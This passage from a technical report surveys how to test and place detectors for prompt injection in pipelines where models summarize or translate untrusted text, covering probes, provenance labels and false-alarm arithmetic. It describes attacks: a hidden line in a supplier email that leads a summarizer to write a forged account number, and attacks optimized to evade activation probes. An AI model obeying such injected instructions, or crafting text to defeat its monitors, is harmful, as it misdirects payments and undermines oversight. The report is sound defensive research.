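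Summarizers can weaken warnings in the same way. Hu told summarizers to preserve the label that marked a claim of authorization as unverified. Some of them kept the words but moved them to the end, after stating the authorization as fact. A search for the label would have counted these summaries as faithful.

To catch reworded instructions, a test has to compare meanings. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe a program called NeuroTaint that checks an agent's log after a run, starting with the cheapest method:

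1. It searches the agent's action for a canary that it had added to the untrusted text.
2. It measures how much of the action's wording also appears in the untrusted text.
3. It converts both texts to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how similar they are.
4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the source, because one planted sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long page.
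5. If nothing matches, it asks a judge model whether the agent would have taken the same action had the untrusted text been neutral.

The last step is necessary because an instruction can change what an agent does without leaving any trace in the wording. For example, a planted policy might make an agent forward an ordinary message to a new address.

On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the cases in which untrusted text had affected an action, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Cai and colleagues created these scenarios to cover the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint is meant to detect, so it may be less accurate in other scenarios. In the last step, the judge model only predicts what the agent would have done, so a team with a test environment can do better by rerunning the agent several times on a clean version of the document.

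Similarity in meaning between the output and the planted instruction shows that some of the instruction survived, but not whether it is still a command. A summary that neutralizes the instruction and one that only rewords it both resemble the planted text, so a person or a judge model has to read the output and decide which it is. Miceli-Barone and Sun used a model for a simpler version of this task, sorting outputs into translations, answers and everything else.

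Choosing a better canary can reduce the problem. In the supplier's email, the attacker needs the number 7730 to reach the payments agent, so a team can search for that number however the summarizer phrases the request. This doesn't work for attacks that succeed by making the model leave something out, such as the ones that kept break-ins out of Pandey and Bhujang's log summaries.

### The same detector at every stage

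If a detector catches fewer attacks in the summaries than a different detector catches in the original documents, the cause could be the rewriting or the difference between the detectors. Running the same detector on both texts rules out the second explanation.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, did this with false figures instead of embedded instructions. They set up a chain of four agents to write financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings. After the researcher's step, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, for example by changing dollar amounts by 15–40%.

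Two detectors then checked all four agents' outputs. One was GPT-4o, which had no access to the correct figures, and the other was a program that compared the numbers in the outputs with those figures.

| Output | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
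| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Since the detectors stayed the same, the drop from 97.7% to 76.3% comes from changes in the text. More than half of the drop happened at the first rewrite, when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The GPT-4o column is more realistic because a team checking live reports rarely has a list of correct answers. Singh and Pawar write that every false figure was detectable at the first stage, but by their own count both detectors missed 2.3% at that stage.

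They also treat the undetected false figures as having survived into the final report, which is harder to accept. A later agent may have hidden a false figure in prose or left it out, and the detection rates don't separate the two. In another of their experiments, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as all four agents and no checking, only 60.7% of the false figures remained at the end. So part of the fall in detection may be harmless. A team that runs one detector at every stage still has to separate the outputs that hide a false figure from those that omit it to know which misses matter.

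The Gemini experiment also compared a check after the last agent with the same check at every handoff. With only the final check, 58.4% of the false figures survived, compared with 16.2% when every handoff was checked. The checks between agents passed corrections on to the next agent, while the final check could only flag a figure, so the gap reflects the chance to make corrections as well as the timing of the checks.

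### Giving a later stage the original

Another control is to give a later stage the original text and change nothing else. If that stage's results improve, the rewriting had removed something it needed.

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a chain of models that solves maths problems, one in which each stage receives only the previous stage's output and one in which it also receives the original problem. Both versions use the same model, prompts for each stage and limit on output length. They call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax, and tested 21 open models on two sets of 200 problems.

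In the main comparison, withholding the original reduced accuracy by as much as 40.5 percentage points. Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems in one set without the original and 55.5% with it. The same model solved 79.5% in a single call, so missing information explains much of the chain's poor result, but not all of it.

Adding the original also makes the input longer, which could itself affect the results. To check this, Bu and colleagues gave three models a placebo, a copy of the problem with every word, or every word but one, blanked out. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point, so the gain came from the original's content. They ran the placebo only on the other set of problems, not on the one with the largest tax.

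They also gave the original text to one stage at a time. In a chain where only one handoff lost information, the stage after the loss benefited more than the stage before it, for all seven models tested. A more general rule for predicting which stage would benefit failed when they tested it on new chains, so a team has to measure each stage.

Small changes to a prompt had large effects. When a stage had to list only the quantities in a problem, Gemma-3-12B's tax was 36.5 points. When the researchers also told it to keep the relationships between those quantities, the tax was 7 points. A test result for one summarizing prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model performs with another.

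These chains solved maths problems with fairly small models and no attacker. The tax was smaller in the few comparisons on a non-mathematical task. The study supports using this control, but it doesn't measure how much evidence a detector loses when it reads a summary.

When the text may contain an attack, a team can apply the control to the detector instead of an agent, because giving an agent the original exposes the agent to the embedded instruction. The detector scores each summary alone, then with the original, and then with a placebo of about the same length. If detection improves with the original but not with the placebo, the summary had lost evidence.

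### A test protocol

A team can combine these methods as follows:

1. List every route by which outside text enters the system and every model that rewrites it. Test each route separately, because a model can resist every attack on one route and obey every attack on another.

2. Write at least 100 distinct attacks for each route, and keep a clean copy of every document. Vary the wording and the goal, and include false facts that contain no command. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, fit each attack to its document, for example with a phishing link or a false notice that a subscription has expired. Such attacks are more realistic than an order to print a fixed phrase. Where possible, use a value that the attacker needs, such as an account number, as the canary.

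3. Log the input and output of every model, along with tool calls, detector scores and error messages. Use a program that the models can't influence. The test system in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) keeps such logs, with snapshots of the environment before and after each run, so that it doesn't have to rely on agents' reports of their own actions.

4. Run the attacks in a closed environment with fake accounts and mailboxes. Let the detector record its verdicts without blocking anything, so that the later stages still run. Confirm that the upstream model received each instruction, and count the runs in which it didn't separately.

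5. Sort every upstream output into one of the six outcomes. Search for the canary first, then have a judge model compare the output with the original. Two people should label a sample without seeing the detector's verdicts, and the team should correct the judge if it often disagrees with them. Reading everything is possible in smaller tests, since Khodayari and colleagues checked 5,200 outputs by hand.

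6. Fill in a table like the one for the 1,000 documents and calculate *M*. Give a Wilson interval for every rate, counting each distinct attack once. Also report how often the detector flags the clean documents and how often the chain completes its ordinary task, because a system that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero.

7. Insert prepared outputs for outcomes that rarely occur. If a summarizer obeys one attack in 100, then 1,000 attacks produce only about ten obeyed summaries, too few to measure a detector. Naveed and colleagues altered a single stage's output while a system was running, so that the later stages reacted as they would to a real fault. A team can insert 100 obeyed summaries in the same way, measure how the detector and the payments agent handle them, and use the natural rate of one in 100 for *p<sub>o</sub>*. Prepared summaries may be easier to detect than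 real ones, so some should be copies of real failures.

8. Run the controls. Apply the same detector to the original and to every later output, and then give it the original and a placebo alongside the summary. Rerun the downstream agent on the clean documents to see which of its actions depend on the attack.

9. Repeat the test after any change to a model, a prompt or the software that extracts text. Keep some attacks out of all earlier rounds, so that nobody has tuned the system to them. Finally, let testers who know the defences adapt their attacks to them, and report those results separately.

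## Where detectors should sit

When a detector misses attacks in summaries, a better detector may not help, because the summaries may no longer contain the evidence. The operator may have to move the detector or add another that reads something else.

### What rewriting does to the evidence

Suppose a detector has to decide whether an email contains an embedded instruction. Let *P<sub>A</sub>* be the distribution of attacked emails, *P<sub>C</sub>* the distribution of clean ones, and *S* the set of emails that the detector flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacked emails it flags and the share of clean emails it lets through:

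$$\frac{P_A(S) + \big(1 - P_C(S)\big)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \text{TV}(P_A, P_C)}{2}$$

TV is again the total variation distance, as in Fei and colleagues' limit on authorizers. No detector can exceed the right-hand side, because *P<sub>A</sub>*(*S*) and *P<sub>C</sub>*(*S*) can differ by at most this distance. An ideal detector reaches this bound by flagging every email that is more likely under *P<sub>A</sub>* than under *P<sub>C</sub>*.

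Now let a model *K* rewrite each email, and let *KP<sub>A</sub>* and *KP<sub>C</sub>* be the distributions of the rewritten texts. The data-processing inequality limits the distance between them:

$$\text{TV}(KP_A, KP_C) \;\le\; \text{TV}(P_A, P_C)$$

The best detector for original emails must be at least as good as the best detector for summaries, because anyone who has the original can run the rewriting model on it and then apply any detector designed for summaries.

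For example, suppose an ideal detector could separate attacked emails from clean ones perfectly, which means a distance of 1. A summarizer then removes 40% of the embedded instructions without trace and leaves clear evidence of the other 60%. The detector can now flag only 60% of the attacked emails without flagging any clean ones. The distance falls to 0.6, and the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%.

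The 40% of instructions that the detector misses are harmless to anyone who reads the summaries. But if the summarizer also follows another 10% of the instructions and writes a payment line that looks ordinary, the distance falls to 0.5 and the cap to 75%. These additional cases are dangerous, and even an ideal detector can't recover them.

The inequality applies when the rewriting model works only from the text. A model that also looked up the supplier's bank details in the company's records could add evidence that wasn't in the email. "The original" also has to mean the whole file, because extracting the text from a PDF is already processing and loses information about which words were visible.

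### How a weak detector can still gain

Real detectors are far from ideal, and rewriting can help them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use encryption as an example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a person or an ordinary classifier can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

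They measure this by restricting which prediction models an observer may use. For a permitted set of models *V*, the usable information that a text *X* provides about a label *Y* is

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

A prediction's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Here *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) is the lowest average surprise that any model in *V* can achieve without the text, and *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest with the text.

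Suppose half of a set of Turkish posts are threats and *V* contains only classifiers that read English. They can only guess from the Turkish text, so their average surprise is 1 bit whether or not they see it, and the usable information is zero. Now suppose the posts are translated into English, and the best classifier in *V* gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on nine posts out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth. Its average surprise is about 0.47 bits, so translation has raised the usable information to about 0.53 bits.

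Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The same translation step can make most threats readable to an English classifier and soften a few so much that the classifier misses them. The gain can outweigh the loss, as it did in most of the languages in *Translate, then Detect*. The gain should shrink as detectors improve, because translation adds little to a detector that already works well in Turkish, while the translator's mistakes still make it less accurate.

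Processing can also make text harder for a detector to read without removing any information. Microsoft (2025) describes Spotlighting, a technique that marks untrusted text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. One version encodes the text in base64, which a capable model can decode but a simple text classifier can't, so the classifier has to run before the encoding.

### Five positions compared

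| Position | What the check reads | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the original | All the evidence, if it gets the whole file | Text in a language or format it handles poorly | Scanning every document at full length |
| On the rewritten text | Exactly what the next reader gets | Dropped and obeyed instructions | Scanning one more, usually shorter, text |
| On both, with a comparison | Changes that the upstream model made | False statements that were already visible in the original | Keeping originals, and alarms about legitimate rewording |
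| Inside the upstream model | The model's internal response to the original | Attacks optimized against the check | Access to the model's internals, and training for each model |
| At the action | The sources that influenced the action | False facts that only a person reads | Labelling data sources, and blocking some legitimate tasks |

### On the original, after decoding

A detector that reads the original text has the most evidence, but it may use that evidence poorly. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PromptGuard had an AUROC of 0.998 on texts to be summarized but 0.773 on texts to be classified by sentiment. ProtectAI's detector did better on the sentiment texts (0.997) than on the summarization texts (0.892). The researchers attribute its lower summarization score to longer inputs, where an instruction is easier to hide. Operators therefore need to test a detector on the kind of document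 it will read.

These detectors also flag attacks that would have failed. On the sentiment task, PromptGuard rejected every text containing an attack that the model Qwen3-8B would have resisted, and ProtectAI's detector rejected 86–92% of them. Blocking the document in these cases deprives the user of a summary that would have been fine, while only logging the alarm still provides an early warning.

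Software security has a rule that a program should convert an input to its standard form before checking it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that do the check first. In its example, a program accepts any file path that starts with "/safe_dir/". An attacker submits "/safe_dir/../", which passes the check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the standard form of the path is "/", the root of the file system. The corrected program converts the path first, checks the result, and returns that same result.

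The rule requires the program to check the same text that it later uses. MITRE also warns against decoding an input twice, because the second decoding can produce dangerous content after the check. Ordinary code should therefore decode untrusted documents and convert unusual characters to standard ones before a detector reads the text. The upstream model should then receive exactly the text that the detector checked. The conversion may discard signs of disguise, such as invisible characters, so the system should log them first.

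Proper decoding gives the same result each time and preserves the content, but a language model may change the text or follow instructions in it. Rewriting by a model is therefore not normalization, and the rule of normalizing input before checking it doesn't justify checking a summary instead of the original. The rule does imply that the summary also needs a check, because it is a new text.

A related entry in MITRE's catalogue covers programs that check data before filtering it. A sanitizer could create a new command after the check by deleting a passage and joining the words on either side, so a detector should run again on the cleaned text.

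### On the rewritten text

A detector on the rewritten text reads what the next model or person will receive. It can catch instructions that the rewriting model kept and harmful text that it added. It may also catch instructions that were unreadable in the original, for example because they were in an image or in a language the detector handles badly.

A detector's verdict applies only to the summary it read. Language models can summarize the same email differently on two runs, so a payments agent that asks for a new summary may get text the detector hasn't checked. The system has to store the checked summary and pass that copy to the agent.

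### Comparing the original with the result

An operator can run detectors on both texts and use the pattern of alarms:

- If the detector flags only the original, the upstream model may have dropped the instruction or obeyed it.
- If it flags both, the instruction may have survived, or the summary may be reporting it.
- If it flags only the rewritten text, the upstream model may have added something or made something readable.

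Any of these patterns can also be a false alarm. The first is the most useful because a detector that reads only the summary can't reveal it, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless outcome from a dangerous one. Making that distinction requires comparing the contents of the two texts.

A summary gives an ideal detector no new evidence about the email, since the detector could have produced the summary itself. But comparing the summary with the email shows whether the upstream model changed anything. In the supplier example, the visible email gives an account ending in 1182, while the summary from the model that obeyed the injected instructions gives one ending in 7730. Ordinary code can check that each account number, amount, date and link in the summary appears in the original.

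The comparison has to use the visible text of the supplier's email. The extracted text includes the hidden line, so a program would find 7730 there and accept it. The program would also raise false alarms when a summary correctly adds up two amounts or rewrites a date. A language model could handle more of these cases, but it would have to read the attack, so it should have no tools and return only a fixed set of verdicts.

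The case for this comparison rests mostly on reasoning, not measurement. The closest measurement is Dabirsiaghi's check of compaction summaries against the user's own messages, which caught 77% of false claims. Checking an email's summary against the email is a different problem, because the attacker wrote part of the email.

### Inside the upstream model

A model processes its whole input before it writes anything, a stage called prefill. Its internal activity during prefill reflects the original text, so a detector that reads this activity avoids the losses caused by rewriting. Two papers from August 2026 tested such detectors.

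The first is BASIS, the system that Qin and colleagues built. For every attention head, BASIS adds up the attention that the last input token pays to the operator's instructions, *S<sub>ins</sub>*, and to the untrusted data, *S<sub>data</sub>*. It then calculates

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

If a head gives 30% of its attention to the instructions and 10% to the data, *ρ* is 0.75. If a planted command raises the data's share to 30%, *ρ* falls to 0.5. One linear probe uses these ratios to estimate whether the input contains an instruction, and a second estimates whether the model will follow it. On Qwen3-8B, the first probe relies on only about ten heads and the second on 100–300.

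The first probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models, compared with averages of 0.921 to 0.985 for three detectors that read only the text. The second probe, which has a harder task, averaged 0.953. BASIS rejects an input only if both probes flag it. On the sentiment task with Qwen3-8B, it rejected at most 12.4% of the attacked texts where the model would have resisted the attack, and at most 3.8% of all attacks got past it and worked.

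BASIS was less precise on translation. Averaged over the six models, it caught 92.3% of the attacks that would have worked but also rejected 30.7% of those the models would have resisted. For summarization, the figures were 94.4% and 15.5%. Models were also easiest to attack on translation. Even with the strongest prompt, the average robustness score was 0.487, which implies that about half of the attacks would succeed.

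In a chain, the first probe is probably more useful than the second, because an instruction that the translator ignores still reaches the next model. The operator could use the first probe to alert later stages and the second to stop the translator from writing.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied agents that read emails, web pages and other tool results. They trained linear probes to detect an attack in the latest tool result, whether or not the agent went on to obey it. Each probe's input was the model's hidden state (the list of numbers that represents its processing at one layer) just before the agent began to write.

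Across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, detection AUROC was 0.934–0.979 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all absent from training. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test data to pick the best layer for each model. But 256 training examples were enough to reach 0.909 on one model, so the signal isn't hard to find. The signal weakened once the agent had written a tool call, which is a reason to read it before then.

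Models often followed the injected instructions even when this signal was present. Dong and colleagues therefore had the system begin the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. Attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. Across six models, the share of clean tasks completed changed by between −5.6 and +3.5 percentage points.

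A fixed reminder attached to every tool result did almost as well as the probe for Qwen3.5-27B, cutting attack success to 0.1%, but for Qwen3-8B it cut attack success only to 18.2%. The probe therefore adds the most for weaker models, and many upstream models are small.

Companies that sell models through an interface usually don't give access to the internals that a probe reads. Dong and colleagues partly solved this by giving records of other models' work to Qwen3-8B, whose probe detected attacks about as well as the other models' own probes did. An operator could therefore run a small open model over each original text just to detect attacks, even if a closed model does the summarizing.

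Attackers who know about a probe can target it. Qin and colleagues let an optimization program use the probes' scores to write attacks on one task. Of 50 attacks aimed at the second probe, 12 (24%) worked and got past BASIS, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks. Dong and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 for two models against attacks found by an adaptive search, but the search looked for texts that fooled the agent, not the probe. In their other test, they only asked the model not to represent its awareness of the attack, and the AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.956. The test of BASIS was therefore harder, and the hidden-state probes might do worse under the same conditions.

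### At the action, using provenance

In the last position, ordinary code attaches a label to each piece of data when it enters the system, carries the label along when a model rewrites the data, and checks the label before the agent acts. This check doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. The upstream model can't change the label, however much it rewords an email, because the label isn't part of the text.

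*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. Each label records whether data is trusted and who may read it. When FIDES combines data, the result's label keeps the restrictions of every source. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cai may read one document and Ben, Cai and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cai may read a summary of both.

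In the supplier example, FIDES would work as follows:

1. The email tool returns the message, and its label marks the body as untrusted.
2. FIDES stores the body in a variable, so the main agent gets only the variable's name.
3. A separate model without tools summarizes the body. Its answer goes into another variable, also untrusted.
4. The agent can pass that variable to the clerk without reading it.
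5. If the agent tries to change the supplier's account, code checks the labels first. A policy that requires a trusted account number blocks the change.

Sometimes the agent has to know what a message contains before choosing its next step. FIDES can then limit the separate model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy can accept it while rejecting free text.

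Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with the policies on. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the labels were nearly perfect for the test because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly those fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. In a real system, someone has to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where attacks will appear.

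The policies also stopped legitimate work, as the shares of tasks completed without an attack show.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks failed by design because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Others failed because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

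FIDES doesn't protect the content of the summary. Costa and colleagues note that an instruction in an email could make the separate model write an empty one. Their count of zero also excludes attacks that changed only text. The clerk could therefore still read a false account number, even though the payments agent couldn't use it without approval.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists several limits. The most serious for a chain of models is that the framework treats any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states a related assumption, that nobody has tampered with the tools. But even an untampered web-fetch tool that returns a small model's answer can return an attacker's words, and if its developer forgets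 the label, the framework treats those words as trusted.

Labels also tend to spread, so once the main agent has read one untrusted email, the rest of the run counts as untrusted. Microsoft is considering ways to relax this, including after compaction. That would make agents more useful, but relaxing it after compaction seems risky because compaction can make a forged line look like the user's approval. A summary should keep the strictest label of anything that went into it.

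### A million documents and a hundred attacks

Alarm rates that look good in a test can be useless when attacks are rare. Suppose a company processes a million documents, of which 100 contain an attack, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 attacked documents and 9,999 clean ones. If *π* is the share of documents that contain an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

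$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f} = \frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 336 hours finding 90 attacks, and ten more would get through. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one clean document in 11,000. To establish a rate that low with the Wilson interval, the company would need to test about 43,000 clean documents and get no false alarms.

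An AUROC isn't enough to judge a detector, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no company could use. Test data can also mislead when attacks are much more common in it than in deployment. In the strictest test set that Dong and colleagues report for the model GLM-5.2, 24.5% of the cases contained an attack, compared with one in 10,000 at the invented company.

### What a second detector adds

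Suppose the company adds a second detector with the same rates. It can raise an alarm when either detector flags a document, or only when both do. If the two make errors independently, both flag a clean document with probability *f*². If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the probability is

$$f^2 + r f (1 - f)$$

The same formula gives the chance that both catch an attack, with *d* in place of *f*. The table shows the results for the million documents.

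| Errors | Either flags: attacks caught | Either flags: false alarms | Both flag: attacks caught | Both flag: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99 | 19,898 | 81 | 100 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 96 | 16,928 | 84 | 3,070 |
| Identical | 90 | 9,999 | 90 | 9,999 |

If the two detectors make independent errors and both must flag a document to raise an alarm, almost half of the alarms are genuine. The second detector needs to read only the 10,089 documents that the first one flagged, so it can be slower and more expensive to run. But even a moderate correlation between their errors brings back about 3,000 false alarms.

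Two detectors that respond to the same wording are likely to make correlated errors. Both may flag an article about prompt injection and miss a polite request without attack wording. Running one detector on both the original and the summary doesn't produce independent errors either, because the two texts share much of their content.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, shows that how much an extra detector increases false alarms depends on the documents. Adding a detector for reworded versions of known attacks caused no additional false alarms on 56 harmless texts, but it raised the false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on 339 harmless texts chosen because they contain attack-like words.

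The paper also gives some evidence that combining methods can catch attacks that one method misses. In a set of 50 business documents, 30 of which contained attacks, a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style caught none of the attacks. A system that combined it with two other methods caught 22 and, judging by the reported scores, wrongly flagged two of the 20 clean documents. When an attacker wrote texts too short for the style detector, its detection rate fell from 100% to zero, while a larger combination caught all 20 texts. But those attacks targeted only the style detector, and a real attacker could adapt to the whole combination. Munirathinam acknowledges this by calling the result partial.

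### Where the large companies put their checks

According to Microsoft's documentation, its Foundry service, which companies use to build agents, can check the user's input, a proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are in preview and work only for agents. The check on the tool's response runs before the agent uses it, but if the tool contains a summarizing model, that model has already rewritten the text by the time the check runs.

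An agent's check settings completely replace those of its underlying model, so a developer who sets up checks only for input and output leaves tool traffic unchecked. The checks also don't cover audio models such as Whisper, so an operator who transcribes speech with Whisper has to send the transcript to a detector separately. In documentation for an older version of the service, Microsoft says its checks work better when they can distinguish the parts of a prompt. A harness removes that distinction when it inserts a summary as a user message.

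Microsoft combines detection by its Prompt Shields classifier with fixed rules, such as blocking known ways of sending data out through image links, and in some cases requires a person to approve the action. It calls the classifier probabilistic, meaning that it will miss some attacks. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker can get an agent to do anything that a user can.

Google checks content before Gemini uses it in an answer. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, the app may show a warning and then use none of the content, or leave out only the suspicious part. The warning gives the user some evidence of the problem. The page doesn't include detection rates.

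Dong and colleagues cite two checks that run inside models, an activation classifier at OpenAI and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier. Both look for requests about harmful topics, which don't include a request to update a bank account. Claude Code handles untrusted text with a separate web-fetch model, which serves more to isolate the text than to detect attacks, while the Guardian component in OpenAI's Codex checks the agent's actions.

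### A placement for each pipeline

**Transcribing before moderation.** The text moderator should read the exact transcript that later models receive. For PDFs, the system should also extract the text, transcribe an image of the page, and flag words that appear only in the extracted text. For audio, it should raise an alarm when an audible recording produces an empty transcript. Keuper's tests and the *CrackedPDFs* benchmark each support part of the PDF check, but the full check and the audio alarm are recommendations based on reasoning.

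**Translating before classification.** The toxicity classifier should usually read the translation, unless a good classifier exists for the original language. The detector for embedded instructions should read the original post, because the translator may obey an instruction and leave no sign of it. If the operator runs the translation model, a probe like the first one in BASIS can serve as this detector. Measurements support each choice separately, and there is some evidence that probes work across languages. A probe that Dong and colleagues trained only on English had an AUROC of 0.940 on Chinese. The two detectors have not been tested together on posts that are both toxic and written to manipulate the translator, so the case for combining them rests on reasoning.

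When a model summarizes untrusted text before an agent acts, the most important check is on the action. Code should label every email and web page as untrusted, give each summary the label of its sources, and require a trusted source or a person's approval for payments and changes to records. The FIDES results directly support this approach, though they also show that agents complete fewer tasks under it. Code should also keep the labels when an agent's history is compacted.

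A detector on the original emails is still worth running, mainly to log attempts and warn staff. If attacks are rare and the false-alarm rate is 1%, blocking every flagged email would stop about a hundred genuine emails for each attack. To protect a clerk who reads the summary, the system can compare its account numbers, amounts and links with those in the visible email and show any mismatch beside the summary. The case for this comparison rests on reasoning rather than test results, and it wouldn't catch a forged amount that appears in the visible email. The clerk would still have to confirm a new account by phoning the supplier on a number from the company's own records.
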